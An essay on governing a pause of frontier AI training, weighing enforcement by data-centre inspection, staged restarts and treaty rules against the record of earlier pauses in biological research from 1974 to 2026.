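At a New York conference in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied that enforcing one would require "an exhaustive surveillance state". Constantin (2026), in *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*, reports that Hendrycks would exempt narrow systems, such as the protein-structure model AlphaFold, and let companies keep selling access to existing models.

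At first, such a pause would require inspectors in large data centres. Few people would notice them, because clusters of 10,000 AI chips are hardly ever kept in private homes. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres of any kind above ten megawatts. The number has surely grown since then, but international inspectors already monitor more than 700 nuclear facilities, so the task is not unreasonably large.

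Hodak's objection becomes stronger the longer a pause lasts. By the same estimate, there are between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres above a tenth of a megawatt, which is enough for about 100 H100s. Millions of ordinary commercial buildings use that much power too. If research kept reducing the compute that dangerous systems need, inspectors would have to look inside more and more of these buildings. Governments could restrict research to prevent that, but they would then have to watch researchers instead, perhaps with the interviews and monitoring software on Scher's list.

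Scher and colleagues say that monitoring consumer computers would be morally undesirable even if it were possible, and they present the research ban as a way to avoid it. They also argue that a superintelligence would threaten freedom more than their treaty would, because between one and ten people might control it. That comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is close. The treaty would still give governments new powers that they could misuse, so courts and legislatures would need to limit what inspectors could look for and how they could use what they found.

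Hodak is therefore wrong about a pause of a year or two on the largest training runs, but he may be right about one lasting decades, unless governments can slow research with fairly light monitoring of a small profession.

### Points of control in biology

Biology has no equipment that could be controlled as narrowly as AI chips. Laboratories use freezers, fermenters and common chemicals that brewers, hospitals and schools also buy, and a small laboratory doesn't use enough electricity to stand out as a ten-megawatt data centre might. The nearest thing to a narrow point of control is made-to-order DNA, which many biologists buy from specialised suppliers.

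A DNA supplier that screens its orders compares each requested sequence with those of known dangerous microbes and toxins, and checks who the customer is. If an order looks suspicious, a specialist asks what it is for and can refuse to fill it. Many of the largest suppliers have screened orders voluntarily since 2009 through an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium.

Rules for screening synthetic DNA orders were still incomplete in the United States and Europe in early 2026. A 2024 White House framework required researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. No federal law required every supplier to screen, though a bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would do so. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in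 its Biotech Act in December 2025, but the European Parliament and national governments must approve the law before it takes effect. Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024.

Compulsory screening would make it harder for someone to obtain the DNA of a dangerous virus, and it would barely inconvenience most biologists. But screening software is better at recognising known dangers than new ones, and a rule in one country doesn't bind suppliers in another. Some laboratories can also make their own DNA, so the rules need to cover DNA synthesis machines as well as suppliers.

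Screening DNA orders could not enforce a halt to all synthetic biology, because most of the work uses harmless sequences. A supplier can't tell from an order for a yeast gene whether the customer is studying yeast or redesigning it. Governments would have to define the field and then inspect laboratories directly. Biologists don't agree on where ordinary genetic engineering ends and synthetic biology begins, so a ban would either cover much of modern biology or lead to repeated disputes about what it covered.

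Governments could state a ban on mirror life in one sentence: nobody may make a reproducing cell out of mirror-image molecules. Scientists would know whether they were breaking it. Ordinary DNA screening would not help much, because the danger comes from the molecules' handedness rather than their sequence. But few laboratories have the skills, and a project would probably need years of funding and unusual materials, so funders, colleagues and suppliers would have many chances to notice. A secret state laboratory could still escape detection, but it would have little to gain from the work.

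### Restarting after a pause

Some critics fear that a pause on AI would make the restart more dangerous. If chips keep improving while training stops, developers will have a surplus of computing power when the pause ends, and their models could improve suddenly. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* quotes this argument from the AI researcher Nora Belrose. At the rate of improvement between 2006 and 2021, the same money would buy 16 times as much computing power after ten years and 256 times as much after 20.

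Unused ideas could produce an even bigger jump. If research continued during a five-year pause and efficiency improved threefold a year, developers could do 243 times as much with the same compute. Chips would also cost about a quarter as much for the same performance, so developers could do nearly a thousand times as much on the same budget.

PauseAI calls this a serious concern but replies that it would also pause improvements in chips and training methods, although it admits that methods are harder to police. It adds that if the pause lasts until developers can build safe AI, they will apply that knowledge to the more powerful models as well.

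The second reply assumes that safety methods developed on small models will still work after a thousandfold jump, which would itself need testing. A better answer is to raise the cap in stages. Governments could lift it from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP, study the new models for several months, and raise it again only if the results were good. Developers would still have a surplus of chips and ideas, but they could not use it all at once. Governments would need to keep the pause's inspectors in place throughout the staged restart.

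They would also have to agree that the conditions for ending the pause had been met. PauseAI says at one point that development should resume when there is broad agreement that developers know how to build frontier AI safely, and at another when "provably safe AI becomes possible". The second condition is much stricter and might never be met. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions, including a years-long record of solving alignment problems, expert agreement that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse. These are more practical, but people could still argue for years about whether the record was long enough.

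The rules for deciding when to end a pause may matter as much as the conditions for ending it. The draft agreement has no end date, and every member of the executive council must consent to any change. If the United States thought AI was safe and China did not, the pause would continue. A country can leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up its large chip clusters, and others could still attack it if it began forbidden work. These rules are meant to stop cheating, but they would also constrain a government that correctly believed the danger had passed.

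An agreement that expired unless both countries renewed it would avoid this problem, but either country could then restart the race by refusing to sign. If the danger is extinction, it makes more sense for the pause to continue by default, because people may not survive restarting too early, while a pause that lasts too long can be corrected. The council could reduce the risk of a permanent pause by publishing its tests in advance and voting on them at the conferences that the draft already requires every three years. Members that voted to continue the pause should have to say which test the developers had failed and what would change their minds.

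A pause on AI is more likely to collapse too early than to last forever. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may have to choose between keeping the agreement while a secret project approaches superintelligence and cancelling it to build superintelligence first. Each improvement in efficiency would bring that choice closer.

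## What earlier pauses in biology achieved

Nobody has tried a treaty like the one MIRI's researchers drafted, but biologists have paused risky research several times since 1974, either because they agreed to stop or because the US government stopped funding the work. These cases give some idea of who obeys a pause, how long it lasts and whether anyone shows that the work is safe before it resumes.

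### The recombinant DNA pause of 1974

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the combined molecule, called recombinant DNA, inside bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to do this with DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so he put the experiment off.

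In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* that asked researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One kind might give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other used DNA from animal viruses. Other research could continue. The pause would last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The second condition meant that researchers could resume the experiments without knowing how dangerous they were, as long as they could contain them.

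The pause lasted about seven months, and nobody is known to have broken it. In February 1975 some 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work should resume, with stricter precautions for experiments suspected of being riskier. The precautions included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside them. Participants still wanted to put off a few of the most dangerous experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the American research, issued detailed guidelines in June 1976 and required its grant holders to follow them.

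The scientists at Asilomar agreed on rules with almost no new evidence about the danger. Most of the evidence came after work resumed. In 1977 specialists in infectious disease concluded that the standard laboratory strain was very unlikely to become an epidemic pathogen. Tests on mice then showed that viral DNA carried inside bacteria was much less infectious than the virus itself. NIH began to relax its guidelines at the end of 1978. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regret the alarm.

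When a hazard is uncertain, it makes sense to start with strict rules and loosen them as evidence comes in, as long as the first mistakes stay small. A weakened bacterium that escaped from a sealed laboratory would probably have died. The same approach would be reckless for an AI system that could break out of its containment.

The guidelines have lasted much longer than the pause. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace them, after nearly 50 years, with a policy that covers all biological hazards. The proposed changes include extending the rules to natural microbes that cause disease in humans (NIH, 2026). Biologists have done a great deal of work under the guidelines, so permanent rules need not stop research.

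### What Asilomar left out

The organisers of Asilomar kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda so participants could concentrate on laboratory accidents. A few lawyers and some journalists attended, but nobody represented the public. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists had imposed and lifted the pause on their own.

Events in Cambridge, Massachusetts, suggest that the public would have been less of an obstacle to agreement at a broader meeting than the organisers feared. In July 1976, two weeks after NIH issued its guidelines, the city council halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT. It appointed a board of local residents, who spent months questioning scientists on both sides. The board recommended letting the work resume with some extra local safeguards, and the halt ended in February 1977.

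The omission of weapons was more serious. The Soviet Union sent scientists to Asilomar while it was setting up a huge secret programme to engineer germs for war, in breach of a treaty it had already signed. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. The biologists' agreement was never meant to restrain a state that was secretly developing weapons. The problem is worse with AI, because a government has much more to gain from secretly building powerful AI than from most germ weapons.

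### The H5N1 halt of 2012

The next major pause followed work on H5N1 bird flu, which had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it but rarely spread from person to person. In late 2011 it emerged that two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had made versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a rough guide to how flu behaves in people. A US advisory board asked the journals to leave out key details.

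In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day halt to work that could make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals. Surveillance, vaccine research and other flu work continued. The researchers wanted time to explain the benefits of their experiments and to let governments and international organisations discuss how to handle the risks, but they did not promise to show that the experiments were safe.

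Governments could not write rules in 60 days, and the halt lasted just over a year. When the researchers ended it in January 2013, they said some countries had settled the conditions for such work and others nearly had. Laboratories that had American funding or were in countries that had not yet decided were supposed to keep waiting. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the US government released its new policies the following month.

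As in 1974, nobody is known to have broken the pause. It was easy to keep because only a few laboratories did this kind of work and their leaders had signed the announcement. The pause stopped new experiments but not the spread of the results that had caused the alarm. The advisory board changed its mind in March 2012, and both papers appeared in full by the end of June.

The public did learn more about those results. Fouchier explained, for instance, that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died of it, but his laboratory knew that before the halt began. By the end of the halt, governments had procedures for deciding which experiments to fund, but they knew little more about how likely an accident was or how bad it would be.

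### The funding pause of 2014 to 2017

In the summer of 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. Both incidents made it harder to believe that good laboratories don't make mistakes, though neither involved gain-of-function research.

In October the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. It asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. NIH found that the pause affected 21 projects. Agencies could exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security, and NIH eventually exempted ten of the 21, five on flu and five on MERS. The pause probably covered too much research at first, since nearly half the projects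 were later exempted.

The funding pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy on such research, which took three years and two months. Officials commissioned a risk assessment of more than 1,000 pages, which mostly compared altered viruses with natural ones. The assessment showed which changes would make an outbreak worse, but there was too little data on human error in laboratories to estimate how likely an outbreak was. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when its parent department set up a committee to review any proposal likely to create an enhanced pandemic germ.

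Officials learned more about relative risk during those three years than anyone did during the H5N1 halt. They required reviewers to weigh each experiment's risks against its benefits, but they still did not require proof that the experiments were safe.

The committee met in private and examined only a handful of projects in its first five years. It approved flu work by both Kawaoka and Fouchier, which most people learned from a 2019 news report in *Science*. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*, critics wanted to know more about how officials reached their decisions and pointed out that the rules did not cover some experiments without federal funding. Boston University officials said a disputed study there was one of these.

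Reform was slow. Zimmer and Mueller (2023) reported that the government's biosecurity advisers began discussing changes in January 2020 but put them on hold to focus on the pandemic. In May 2024, the White House issued rules that required special reviews for more studies but were narrower than an earlier proposal, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024).

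### The order of May 2025

Those rules never took effect, because President Trump set them aside on 5 May 2025, the day before they were due to start. Universities had already prepared to follow them. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that no single federal law governs laboratory safety in the United States and that federal policy generally doesn't cover privately funded research. Much of the system therefore consists of conditions on grants, which a president can change quickly.

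Trump's order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025) suspended federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until officials had written a new policy. They took 441 days to write it, although the order gave them 120.

The suspension was much broader than the one in 2014. It covered research on any infectious agent or toxin if the work could have serious consequences for society and might, among other things, make the agent more harmful, more transmissible or harder to treat. NIH told researchers in its *Implementation Update* (2025) that it would not accept requests for exceptions.

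By July 2025 NIH had suspended more than 40 awards. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 on tuberculosis. Most of these studied how the bacterium resists antibiotics, survives treatment or evades the immune system. NIH's own reviewers had judged nearly a dozen of the tuberculosis studies safe, but the deputy director added them to the list anyway. ASM (2025), formerly the American Society for Microbiology, sent NIH a letter of protest on behalf of forty organisations.

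The campaigners have a strong case. Tuberculosis kills over a million people a year, so delaying research on drugs and vaccines could lead to many deaths. It also spreads slowly and doctors can usually cure it, which makes it a poor fit for a policy aimed at preventing the next pandemic. A few of the suspended projects may have carried real risks, but an agency that doesn't consider requests for exceptions has no good way to identify them.

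### From a pause to a ban

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, released on 20 July 2026, bars federal agencies from funding any dangerous gain-of-function research. The policy lists seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily or bringing back an extinct one, that can put research in this category if the consequences could be severe enough. The ban also covers creating a mirror organism, which counts as making an agent more harmful.

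Researchers have to state in writing whether their project falls, or might fall, within the definition. Doubtful projects go to a new independent body, which should give its view within 90 days. The standard of proof is fairly low. Research counts as potentially dangerous if experts would expect a dangerous outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", even if they are far from certain, but remote possibilities don't count. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose their federal funding for up to five years.

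For research that meets the definition, the pause has become a ban with no end date. A scientist can't get federal money for it by promising better containment. If a project might meet the definition, the scientist must submit a plan for avoiding dangerous gain-of-function research, rather than for doing it safely. Officials must review the policy at least every four years and could relax it later, but the policy states no test that would lift the ban if met.

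Scientists disagreed about the resulting policy. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, said agencies could apply it in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity specialist, thought it was meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes an officer of the American Society for Microbiology who would rather fund safer laboratories and better training than prohibit research that helps detect and treat illness.

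Lipsitch's complaint is the most important for anyone designing a pause. The policy depends on phrases such as "significant negative societal consequences", which two honest reviewers could easily read differently. Researchers who can't tell in advance whether an experiment is forbidden may drop useful work, and bolder ones may go ahead with more dangerous experiments.

The suspended projects did not restart when the policy appeared. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says they stay paused until agencies have published guidance and the review body exists. The guidance was due by mid-November. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes with entries as late as 16 November, still described the research as paused and advised institutions to watch for guidance. Some of these scientists have therefore waited well over a year for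 officials to complete administrative work, and nothing they could have learned about the safety of their own experiments would have shortened the wait.

In November 2026, NIH published its guidance on the overdue rules for screening DNA orders. Researchers with federal funding have until July 2027 to switch to suppliers that follow those rules.

### How mirror life and frontier AI compare

The two voluntary pauses worked best, at least in the sense that people kept to them and they ended. In both cases, few people had to agree, everyone knew roughly what they had to stop, no company was losing money, and nobody had to wait very long. Many of the scientists also depended on the same public funders, who could cut off anybody who cheated.

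The table shows which of these conditions held in each case, and which would hold for a halt to mirror life or frontier AI.

| Case | Few practitioners | Clear boundary | Common funder | Low commercial stakes | Short term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Yes | Yes, seven months |
| H5N1, 2012–13 | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Yes | Yes, one year |
| Funding pause, 2014–17 | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes | No, over three years |
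| Suspension since 2025 | No | No | Yes | Mostly | No, and still in force |
| Mirror life | Yes | Yes, for making a living cell | Partly | Yes | No, but little is lost by waiting |
| Frontier AI | Yes, counting companies | No | No | No | Only if the pause has an early end date |

Mirror life looks a lot like the cases where a pause went well. The main difference is that a ban on it would have no planned end, though so little depends on the work that a long wait would do little harm. The American funding ban already removes one likely source of money. It doesn't bind private funders or other countries, and the policy states that Congress would have to act before the government could stop all such research.

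Frontier AI clearly meets only the first condition. A handful of companies could agree on a pause in one meeting, as the flu researchers did, but each would give up far more. Berg and his colleagues published their letter almost two years before the first company was founded to exploit recombinant DNA. Once such companies existed, rules became harder to pass. Members of Congress introduced several bills in 1977 to extend the NIH guidelines to private industry, but none became law. AI companies were already competing for customers when the 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause, and none of them paused.

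AI developers have no equivalent of NIH, because their money comes from investors and customers. The nearest equivalent is probably the small group of companies that make advanced chips. A government that controlled the supply of chips could punish a developer for breaking a pause, much as NIH can punish a researcher by withdrawing a grant. But chipmakers profit from every sale, so the government would have to force them to refuse customers, whereas NIH only has to withhold its own money.

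The record also suggests that pauses can last much longer than planned. The H5N1 halt lasted about six times as long as its organisers intended, and the 2025 order's deadline for a new policy slipped by more than ten months. Both delays happened because governments were slow to write rules. An AI pause that depended on new institutions could easily overrun in the same way, unless commercial pressure ended it first.

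### The limits of four cases

Four pauses are too few to establish a general rule. Suppose nobody covered by any of them ever cheated. If such pauses normally failed 53% of the time, there would still be about a 5% chance of four successes in a row. So by the usual statistical standard, we can't rule out that half of all pauses fail. Even this calculation overstates the evidence, because it treats the four as independent. Three of them were part of one long argument about dangerous germs, involving many of the same people and the same American agencies.

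The favourable conditions also tended to occur together, so it is hard to tell which of them mattered. The halt in H5N1 research, for instance, involved few researchers and low commercial stakes, and it might have lasted without one of these conditions but not without the other.

Choosing cases where people did stop also makes pauses look easier than they are. Governments ignored the 2012 demand for a moratorium on synthetic biology and never adopted the firm moratorium on gene drives that campaigners wanted. In 2015 an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to make gene-edited babies until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had done it. The boundary was clear, and he crossed it with few rivals, no approval from his field and little obvious commercial reason.

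No one can tell how much harm the pauses prevented. No known epidemic has come from recombinant DNA, but the guidelines may have worked or the danger may always have been small. Later evidence mostly supports the second explanation. In all four cases, scientists resumed the disputed work without first showing that it was safe. The cases are therefore reasonable precedents for stopping briefly to write rules, but a pause on AI that lasts until developers prove they can control it would be new.
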